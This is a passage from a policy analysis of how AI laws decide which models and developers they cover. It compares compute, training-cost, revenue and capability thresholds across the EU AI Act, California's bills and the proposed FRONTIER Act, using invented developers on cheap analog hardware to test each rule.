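Neither bill specifies what to do when a machine has no market price. Google rents out the AI chips it designs, so an auditor can look up their hourly price. A company that builds an analog machine and uses it only for its own models would have no published price or cloud provider's invoice to show an auditor.

Suppose the machine trains a model for $1.4 million that would cost $139 million to train on GPUs. A regulator could price the training in at least three ways:

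- **GPU rent.** The developer could calculate what the same training would have cost on rented GPUs, or $139 million. This seems closest to the Californian wording, which puts a market price on a quantity of computing power. But the regulator would first have to convert the analog machine's work into digital operations, which a cost test was supposed to make unnecessary.
- **The maker's own cost.** This gives $1.4 million and depends entirely on the company's accounts, including how it spreads the cost of designing the machine.
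- **A hypothetical rent.** With no competitors, the maker could charge anything up to the price of the GPUs its customers would otherwise use. It might ask $70 million. Once rivals built similar machines, the rent would fall towards $1.4 million.

Tax authorities estimate hypothetical prices when one part of a company sells to another, usually by looking for similar sales between unrelated companies. There would be no similar sales for the first machine of its kind, so the developer could defend almost any figure as "reasonably assessed", the standard in both bills, and a regulator would have little evidence to contradict it.

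### When the hardware succeeds

The case for a cost trigger is clearly weaker once the machine has a market price. If developers can rent analog machines and train the model for $1.4 million, the run would fall below a $100 million threshold by a factor of about 70, yet the model would keep any dangerous capabilities it would have had if trained on GPUs. Even a price drop of about 28% would be enough to bring a $139 million run below the threshold.

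A cost threshold therefore doesn't mention hardware, but the models it covers still depend on the hardware used to train them. If analog machines turn out to be much cheaper than GPUs, developers will adopt them, and the threshold will miss the models trained on them. The threshold will cover those models if the machines turn out to be more expensive, but then few developers will use them for large runs.

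A defender could reply that leading companies will spend the savings on larger models, as they have until now. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the cost of training rose even as computation became cheaper, because developers increased the amount they used faster than its price fell. A company that continued to spend $139 million would stay above the threshold and get a far more capable model. This is a good argument if the purpose is to watch the leaders, but it does not address the companies that follow them. Those companies could reproduce today's most capable models for a small fraction of the price and would have no duty to report incidents or protect the parameters from theft.

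Ordinary progress has a similar effect without any change in the type of chip. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approving frontier models before release, projected that the cost of training a model as capable as those at the compute threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028, and below $100,000 before 2030. It assumed that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. That accounts for only a factor of four by 2028, so most of the projected 150-fold fall must have another cause, presumably better algorithms. The projection may be too steep, but even a 15-fold fall would bring the cost down to $10 million.

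*Certified Safe* says regulators must choose between raising the compute threshold, to keep their workload manageable, and lowering it, to cover every potentially dangerous model. A threshold set at a fixed sum of money has the same effect as raising the compute threshold over time. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a developer can use more of them each year without being regulated, even though nobody has decided to accept the extra risk.

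SB 1047 would have made this hard to correct. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold, but the bill itself fixed the cost threshold at $100 million. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations because algorithms had improved, a training run of that size would have cost about $14 million and remained exempt.

The bill also tied some penalties to the cost of computing. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The developer of a model that took $139 million of computing could therefore be fined up to $13.9 million for a first violation. If a law covered cheaper models but kept this formula, the developer of an equally dangerous $1.4 million model could be fined only about $140,000.

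### Indexing the threshold

SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures each year in line with California's consumer prices. Statutes usually adjust sums of money this way, which keeps the burden on small companies roughly constant. But consumer prices tend to rise while the price of computation falls. With inflation at 3% a year, the $100 million threshold would become $134 million after ten years. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, the trend Heim and Koessler cite, $134 million would then buy about 36 times as many operations as $100 million did at the start.

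A legislature could index the threshold to the price of computation instead, so that it fell as chips became cheaper:

threshold now = original threshold × (price per operation now ÷ original price per operation)

If every developer pays the same price per operation, indexing the cost threshold to that price turns it back into a compute threshold. At the prices used above, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. When the price halves, the threshold drops to $50 million, which buys the same number. Officials again need to define an operation on an analog machine before they can price one.

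The threshold would also depend on which machines the index tracked. If officials tracked only GPU prices, the threshold would stay near $100 million and miss the $1.4 million model. If they tracked a market in which most developers had moved to hardware a hundred times cheaper, the threshold would drop to $1 million. A university still using GPUs could then be regulated for training a model with only 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

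For a cost threshold to keep covering equally capable models, officials would have to track the least anyone can spend to train a model of a given ability. They would need capability tests to find that amount, and a developer with a cheaper method could stay below the threshold until officials learned of it.

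## Should the law look at the company instead of the model?

A company-based trigger uses a total for the whole company, such as annual revenue or annual spending on AI research, so nobody has to divide costs between models. A company above the threshold has legal duties that can extend to all its relevant work. Much of the literature calls this approach "entity-based" regulation. Like a training-cost threshold, the trigger has hardware-neutral wording.

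### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The dollar figure is only an illustration. The clause counts only spending on general models, meaning those intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical person's. It doesn't mention chips or computing operations.

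They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming harder to define. Suppose a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a successor below the compute threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules cover the successor, and whether they cover later models based on it. A regulator that adds up a company's spending does not have to answer these questions.

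They also see a problem with capability-based triggers. If a company comes under the law only when someone finds a dangerous ability in its model, it has a reason not to test for one. A company already covered because of its size gains nothing by avoiding the tests.

Some dangers don't come from a single model. A spy could steal a valuable training algorithm, or a disloyal employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer could also combine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data with a weaker model that has it. For this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

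A company-wide duty also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. A developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, whatever it called the models involved.

Theft, sabotage and frequent modification are good reasons for company-wide duties, but they don't show that revenue or spending should decide which companies those duties apply to. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. Brundage and many co-authors, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, want auditors to examine a company's practices as a whole, but would choose the companies by how capable their systems are.

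### Do companies avoid growing?

Ball had already given a reason to prefer company size in spring 2024, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that developers try to reduce compute even without a law, because it is a cost, and that a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so, whereas "firms do not in general try to become smaller". Ball's example of regulation by size is Dodd-Frank, the 2010 US law that treats larger and smaller banks differently, although he notes that economists have documented many incentive problems with it.

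This is a good argument for a revenue threshold but a weaker one for a threshold on research spending, which is also a cost. A company with a $1.1 billion research budget could drop below a $1 billion threshold by switching to cheaper hardware, unless it spent the savings on larger projects.

An argument Ball made in the same article also counts against his later proposal. He wrote that a compute threshold covering only the largest firms would do little for safety, because those firms already took safety seriously and smaller ones would soon match their models. The 2025 paper proposes regulation for a different purpose, mainly to help the government and the public learn about the risks of the most advanced systems. That purpose justifies requiring the largest developers to report, since they have most of the information, but it is a weaker reason to exempt smaller companies from rules against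 theft or misuse.

### How far the law has moved

The states' $500 million revenue threshold, which decides which developers have the heavier duties, counts affiliates' revenue as well as the developer's own. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses their combined gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a frontier AI company with no sales would count as large if its owner were a supermarket chain with revenue above the threshold.

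Illinois has the same rule on affiliates, according to Latham & Watkins, and so does New York's law. In New York, revenue also affects who can be fined. The New York State Senate's text includes civil penalties for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, but only for large frontier developers.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes federal rules that would apply only to large companies. They would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the states', but the framework has no lighter set of duties for smaller developers. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

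In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes a spokesperson as saying the bill represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also describes the bill as a legal version of the framework's ideas, so its scope is probably similar. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with its own revenue and spending tiers. They objected mainly that Anthropic's bill lacked standards for evaluators and that it would be hard to block a dangerous model under it. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws.

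The state laws and Anthropic's framework all depend on an operation count, which could fail on unfamiliar hardware even if a company's accounts were clear. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains all its models on analog arrays, and a court decides that the arrays perform no "integer or floating-point operations". The company would then not be a frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue. Anthropic's test would probably have the same gap. Anthropic does acknowledge in the framework that dangerous models may come to need fewer FLOP, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

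If the company still trained one large model on GPUs, California's law and Anthropic's proposal would give different results. In California, the company would be a large frontier developer, but its safety framework would have to cover only its frontier models, which might not include the analog ones. Anthropic proposes risk reports on every model a developer offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Under that rule, if the company had a single GPU model above 10^25 FLOP, it would have to report on its analog models too.

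### What an auditor can check

Total revenue is probably the easiest measure to verify, because an accountant has often already checked it. Public companies publish audited accounts, and private ones report their income on tax returns, though an AI regulator might need new legal powers to see those returns.

Affiliates take more work to trace. New York requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any point in the past five years. The list will help officials find connected companies, but a developer won't file one if it overlooks an affiliate and wrongly considers itself small. Companies could also split their spending among several legal entities to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such schemes in corporate, labor and banking law, for example by treating companies under common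 control as one. They expect a sham to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Revenue from AI is harder to measure than total revenue. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to office software that 50 million people subscribe to for $30 a month, without changing the price. The software brings in $18 billion a year. If an accountant attributes 2% of that to AI, the company has $360 million in AI revenue, which is below Anthropic's threshold. At 3%, it has $540 million, which is above the threshold.

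Research spending raises similar questions. Companies often report one total for research and development without separating out AI, and the same chips may train models at night and serve customers during the day. A company that buys $3 billion of chips for research spends $3 billion in cash that year, but records an expense of only $600 million if it depreciates them evenly over five years. A law would have to specify which figure counts. These questions matter little for a company that spends $5 billion a year.

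### What a company knows in advance

A developer can check last year's revenue in January and know whether it will be above the states' revenue threshold for the rest of the year. Company lawyers are used to such tests. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, presumes that an online platform is a "gatekeeper" if its owner has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the platform has enough users. Even so, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued in court that its market value came mainly from its business in China, and lost in 2024.

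Using last year's revenue delays the heavier duties for fast-growing companies. A startup whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would have only the lighter duties until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause reduces the delay by including planned spending. The law would still be fairly clear to the company, which knows its own plans, but a regulator would need to see its internal budgets.

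### Four developers

The table applies three tests to four imaginary developers. The first test combines the states' revenue and 10^26 FLOP thresholds, the second is Anthropic's, and the third is Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. The research company and the government laboratory both use GPUs to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | States' heavier duties | 10^25 FLOP, plus AI revenue or research spending | Research spending alone |
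|---|---|---|---|
| Company with $10 billion in AI revenue and a $2 billion AI research budget, using only analog arrays | no, if the arrays' work counts as zero | no, if the arrays' work counts as zero | yes |
| Research company with no revenue and a $1.2 billion AI research budget | no | yes | yes |
| Government laboratory with a $1.2 billion AI research budget | not in New York | possibly | yes, but hard to check |
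| Team of 20 with a cheap analog machine | no | no | no |

The research company is funded by investors, and their money isn't revenue. Under the state laws, it would have the heavier duties only if a large company controlled it. Five rich companies could each own a fifth of it without any of their revenue counting, as long as they didn't control it together. A test of research spending solves most of this problem, but a company that spent $900 million would still be exempt, even though that is enough for six training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $139 million each. California may eventually close the gap, because its annual review also covers whether the definition of a large developer fits "well-resourced" companies.

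A government laboratory may have no revenue either. New York's definition of a "person" lists companies, associations and other nongovernmental organizations, so a government body seems to be outside the law whatever its budget. The law also exempts academic AI research at accredited universities in the state. Ball and Ramakrishnan's phrase "individual or entity" is broad enough to include a state laboratory, but a regulator could hardly verify a foreign or military laboratory's AI budget.

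State ownership also makes affiliates hard to define. A test of common control, read literally, could group a state-owned AI company with the same country's state oil company. The European Commission faced a similar question in 2016, when it reviewed a Chinese company's investment in British nuclear power and added together the revenues of China's state-owned energy companies.

The team of 20 spends $1.4 million to train a model that would have cost $139 million to train on GPUs. If salaries average $500,000, the team spends $11.4 million in a year on salaries and training, or about 1% of the $1 billion threshold. It could pass a revenue threshold later by selling the model, but not if it gave the model away. If a large company bought the team, the buyer's revenue would count.

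### Dangerous small firms and harmless large ones

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. They reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because their systems would pose new or greater risks. If a manageable number of smaller firms posed a particular danger, a separate company-based law could cover them. Otherwise, they favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks. California's legislature took a similar position in SB 53, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then require new legislation.

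This reply is reasonable if large companies reach each dangerous ability first. Regulators would learn about the danger from those companies' reports and have some time to prepare before smaller firms caught up. A cheap new machine could remove that warning, because the small team that built it might be the first to train a model with a dangerous ability. A company-based trigger therefore works, whatever the hardware, only as long as the most powerful models cost a great deal of money to develop.

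The opposite objection is that the law would burden large companies whose work is harmless. A test of research spending would cover a company that spent $1.2 billion a year on general-purpose models, even if all of them were well behind its competitors'. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the burden could be small, since a company with no major new capabilities would have little to report and could easily afford the paperwork. Stricter rules would be much harder to justify for a company that nobody had shown to have a dangerous model. The strictest they mention are the licenses and constant inspections required of nuclear power plants.

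## How can several tests be combined?

Lawmakers can combine two or more tests in one trigger, and most AI laws already do. For example, a capability test might catch a dangerous model from a small firm that a company-based trigger misses. Capability tests come too late for duties that apply before training starts, but a developer can already estimate at that stage how many operations the training will use. The way lawmakers combine the tests can change the set of covered models more than moving a threshold would.

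### "And" and "or"

If a law joins two tests with "and", a model has to meet both. With "or", one is enough. Take 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous. Suppose the first test covers 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, while the second covers 80% and 20%. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the average results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered, out of 10 | Harmless models covered, out of 990 |
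|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 9 | 99 |
| Second test alone | 8 | 198 |
| Both tests ("and") | 7.2 | 20 |
| Either test ("or") | 9.8 | 277 |

Regulating only the models that meet every test ("and") exempts most of the harmless models but also nearly three dangerous ones. Regulating any model that meets at least one test ("or") misses almost no dangerous models but imposes unnecessary duties on many developers.

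The errors of different tests are seldom independent, though. On GPUs, an operation count and a cost threshold measure nearly the same thing. On an analog machine that performs few countable operations and costs little to run, both can miss the same model. Joining these two tests with "or" would therefore help less than the table suggests. A capability test fails for other reasons, such as a poor harness or a saturated benchmark, so it is a better test to combine with an operation count.

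A rule that joins its tests with "and" works on unfamiliar hardware only if every test does. The states combine their revenue test with a compute test in this way, so the revenue test would not help if a court counted an analog array's work as zero. If the tests are joined with "or", the rule works as long as one of them does.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects what developers and regulators have to check or prove. Under an "and" rule like that of SB 1047, a startup that has spent $5 million on training knows it is exempt and need not count operations, but a regulator has to prove that a developer met both tests. Under an "or" rule, the regulator has to prove only one, but a developer must check both to be sure it is exempt, even if one of them is an expensive capability test.

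### Presumptions, designation and screening

With a presumption, lawmakers name what they care about, such as dangerous capabilities, and treat an easily measured fact as proof of it until someone shows otherwise. This reduces false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model can rebut the presumption. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which holds most of the evidence. But it creates a new risk that the regulator will accept a bad argument, since the developer supplies many of the test results.

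A presumption does not cover a dangerous model below the threshold, so a law can also give an authority the power to designate models individually. The authority can designate a model that met none of the numerical tests, but only if it knows the model exists, and developers cannot tell from the law beforehand whether their model will be designated. Executive Order 14409 relies on designation for every model. A combined law can instead use numerical tests for ordinary cases and leave only the exceptions to officials.

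Screening uses a cheap test to decide which models get a more accurate, expensive one. Suppose the first test in the table costs $2,000 per model, and the second is now a $500,000 evaluation that always gives the right answer. Evaluating all 1,000 models would cost $500 million. With the screen, evaluators would examine only the 108 models it flags, for a total of $56 million including the screening. The law would then cover nine dangerous models and no harmless ones, but the screen would miss the tenth dangerous model. A regulator could relax the screen until it flagged 99% of the dangerous models, but if it then also flagged 30% of the harmless ones, the total would rise to about $155 million.

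The European Commission uses a screen of this kind to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Under its guidelines, it first checks whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. It then looks at what the model does in practice. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech passes the first step but is not general-purpose, because its abilities are too narrow. A chess program trained with the same amount of compute fails the first step, because it does not generate language, images or video.

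The states' revenue tiers also start with an operation count. The revenue test that follows shows whether the company can afford the heavier duties, but it is no better than the operation count at showing whether a model is dangerous.

### How the AI Act combines its tests

The AI Act uses a standard, a presumption and a power to designate. The standard is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines relative to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified as having systemic risk if either it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

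The presumption in Article 51(2), set at 10^25 floating-point operations, follows the first route. Lawmakers explained this choice in *Recital 111*, where they called training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. They wanted an "initial threshold" that officials would later adjust and supplement with benchmarks.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can argue, when notifying the Commission, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The guidelines make this difficult by placing the burden of proof on the provider and requiring arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, parameter count and training data.

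A provider can't use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs continuous assessment. Filing an argument doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it must send a draft decision and let the provider reply. If it accepts the argument, the duties end when it notifies the provider, but they can return if the facts change.

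The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations. This is hard on a developer that used a lot of compute on a disappointing model, because the Commission treats a large compute total as evidence against the developer when the developer is trying to show that compute is a poor guide to this model's capability. Benchmark scores well below those of the leading models should outweigh the compute total, since the legal standard is about capability.

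Designation deals with models that the presumption misses. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII in *AI Act Documents*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set, and the kinds of input and output. The compute criterion is broader than the one in Article 51 because the European Commission can measure training in floating-point operations or infer its scale from a combination of other variables, such as estimated cost, time or energy. Other criteria cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

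The wording of the compute criterion covers hardware that performs no countable operations, but the criterion may still understate what a model can do, more so as hardware becomes more efficient. A neuromorphic machine might do $139 million worth of GPU training for $1.4 million. At GPU prices, $1.4 million buys about 10^24 operations, so an estimate based on cost would put the training run at a tenth of the European threshold. An estimate based on energy would be just as low if the machine used a hundredth of the electricity. The Commission would then have to rely on the capability criteria, which it can do because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment.

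Suppose the 20 people who built this machine release the model in Europe, and it matches the best models available. The presumption does not apply because there is no count of floating-point operations. But the model has high-impact capabilities, so it still belongs in the class under the first route, and according to the guidelines the provider's duties begin immediately.

A footnote in the guidelines, however, limits the duty to notify, for now, to models that exceed the compute threshold and to certain modified versions of models with high-impact capabilities. The team would therefore have to assess and reduce systemic risks without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. It would also have no published score it could check to learn that it had these duties, so a court applying the principle of legal certainty might hesitate to fine it.

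The Commission would have to find the model and designate it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These should help the Commission find a popular model that outsiders can test, but should help much less with one that a small team offers to a few customers.

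A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It mentioned no designated model in its August announcement. Claims that it has designated a model based on capabilities should be treated as unproven until it confirms them.

### The dispute over 10^25

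Article 51(3) gives two reasons for amending the thresholds, algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency", and they can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper operations are a reason to raise it if the class is supposed to contain only the most advanced models.

The political pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has such a mechanism in Article 52, so they presumably wanted a fuller procedure. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. It could change the threshold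 without reopening the Act, and preferred to keep this separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

In February 2026, an internal European Commission document set priorities for the year. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that officials had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models and of a method for estimating energy consumption.

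A review does not guarantee a new threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. In July, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which amended other parts of the AI Act. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no change to Article 51, which still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and enforcement began the following week with that figure.

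Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American one and shrink the class considerably, since few models exceed that figure. It would also remove the presumption for efficient developers that use between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Neither threshold applies to a machine whose work doesn't count as floating-point operations.

For unfamiliar hardware, the more useful part of Article 51(3) is the power to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The Commission could choose a set of capability tests and a score above which a provider must notify it. The guidelines leave room for a delegated act (a legal measure the Commission adopts under powers in the Act) to create further grounds for notification. The small neuromorphic team could then check the rule to see whether it must notify the Commission. The Commission could also use a delegated act to specify the Annex XIII criteria more precisely,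 so its decision to postpone work on designation matters more for such hardware than the argument about the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), combines operations, revenue and spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drew it from a larger draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It sorts developers into three tiers, using totals for the preceding 36 months that include affiliates.

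| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

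Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. None of the three definitions depends on a model's abilities, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations "according to what a system can do".

To place a developer above its lowest tier, the FRONTIER Act requires both a minimum revenue and a minimum level of spending, whereas Anthropic's proposed framework covers a developer that meets either minimum. Anthropic's framework would therefore cover a research company with a $1.2 billion AI budget and no revenue. The FRONTIER Act would keep that company in its lowest tier however much it spent, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. The Act's $50 million revenue minimum is so low that it exempts few commercial companies, but it does exempt a laboratory funded entirely by investors.

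The drafters did address some weaknesses in earlier company-based tests. Spending counts in full even if an accountant spreads it over several years, so a company that buys chips for AI development cannot report only that year's depreciation. Developers recalculate their totals on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company can change tier during the year.

The bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. The state laws on which the bill is modelled cover both direct and indirect control, so the drafters probably meant to do the same.

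The bill has the same weakness as the state laws on unfamiliar hardware, because every tier starts from the operation count. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. But this power covers only frontier models as the bill defines them, so it might not cover a dangerous model trained on a neuromorphic machine.

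States might not be able to fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports at the frontier. Trahan's office says the bill targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state that wanted to cover neuromorphic models could argue that they fall outside the bill's definition of "frontier AI", but its opponents would surely disagree.

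The bill was still at an early stage in autumn 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of the original package could come together in time for a floor vote in December.

### Who may change the threshold?

A new officer, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the FRONTIER Act's thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds.

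The power is too narrow to carry out the instruction fully. If the Under Secretary concluded that better algorithms had made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, the officer would have to leave them outside the law and ask Congress to amend it. This power also would not let the officer add a capability test or define an operation for analog machines. Read literally, the bill would not even let the Under Secretary reverse a mistaken increase, though a court might allow the officer to repeal the regulation.

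There is a case for letting officials narrow the law's coverage but not widen it. A developer that stays below 10^26 operations can then plan its investments knowing that no official will bring it under the law. Members of Congress who fear that an agency will gradually extend its reach may also find such a bill easier to support. The drawback is that widening the law's coverage would require a new vote in Congress.

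Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose differently in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Congress would have to approve any new definition of the systems covered, which could be broader or narrower, or replace the operation count altogether. Congress had not passed either bill by early October 2026.

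| Law or bill | Who decides on a change | Possible direction | Can the decision-maker add another kind of test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | up or down | yes, benchmarks and indicators |
| California, SB 53 | legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency | up or down | yes, by a new law |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | up only | no |
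| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress | up or down | yes |

The Commission has the broadest power to act without new legislation, but more than a year of debate had not yet produced a new threshold. Giving an agency the authority to update a threshold doesn't ensure that it will. A legislature worried about delay could make the old threshold expire on a set date unless officials renew it, though developers would then face uncertainty as the date approached.

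### Five developers under seven tests

The following developers are invented. The two neuromorphic machines perform no operations that a court would count. The training costs for the GPU models are based on the same price as before, $139 million for 10^26 operations.

| Developer | Operations | Training cost | Model compared with the best | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI development spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
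| Large GPU laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $417 million | equal | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Efficient GPU start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million | six months behind | $40 million | $150 million |
| Rich neuromorphic laboratory | no count | $40 million | equal | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Small neuromorphic team | no count | $1.4 million | equal | none | $11 million |
| Large GPU laboratory with a weak model | 2 × 10^26 | $278 million | two years behind | $8 billion | $3 billion |

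Suppose lawmakers want to cover the first four and exempt the fifth. Suppose also that, under the effective compute test, an older reference recipe would need more than 10^26 operations to match any of the first four models but fewer to match the weak one. The revenue and spending figures have been steady for three years.

| Test | Large GPU laboratory | GPU start-up | Rich neuromorphic laboratory | Small neuromorphic team | Laboratory with weak model |
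|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Capability within a year of the best | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Effective compute above 10^26, from performance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Training cost above $100 million | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| AI development spending above $1 billion a year | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Combination: EU AI Act | yes, presumed | yes, presumed | if the Commission acts | if the Commission acts | yes, unless it rebuts |
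| Combination: FRONTIER Act | yes, top tier | no | no | no | yes, middle tier |

The two performance tests give the desired result for all five developers, partly because the table assumes that measurement is perfect and that somebody has tested the small team's model. Both tests also come too late for early notification.

The FRONTIER Act covers the same two developers as a plain operation count, because revenue and spending only decide how heavy the duties are. Covering developers that meet either an operation or a spending threshold would add the rich neuromorphic laboratory, but still miss the start-up and the small team. Both fall below every threshold based on operations, money or size, so no combination of these tests would cover them without a much lower threshold, and for the small team an operation count would not work at any level.

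The AI Act can cover all four developers, but with different degrees of certainty. The large laboratory and the start-up know before training that they must notify the Commission. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the start-up would lose that certainty and become a candidate for designation, like the two neuromorphic developers.

The Commission would probably find the rich laboratory first. The laboratory is well known, and its $40 million training cost converts to about 2.9 × 10^25 operations at GPU prices. That is above the threshold, so even the compute criterion in Annex XIII would support designation. The small team's $1.4 million converts to a figure below the threshold, so the Commission would need test results to justify designation, and it would first need a reason to run the tests.

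The laboratory with the weak model has the clearest case for an exemption. It notifies the Commission, submits scores that are two years behind the best, and carries out its duties until officials reply. The FRONTIER Act's definition allows no exceptions, so under that act the laboratory would have to pay for a framework and a yearly audit for as long as it stayed above the thresholds, however poor its models were.
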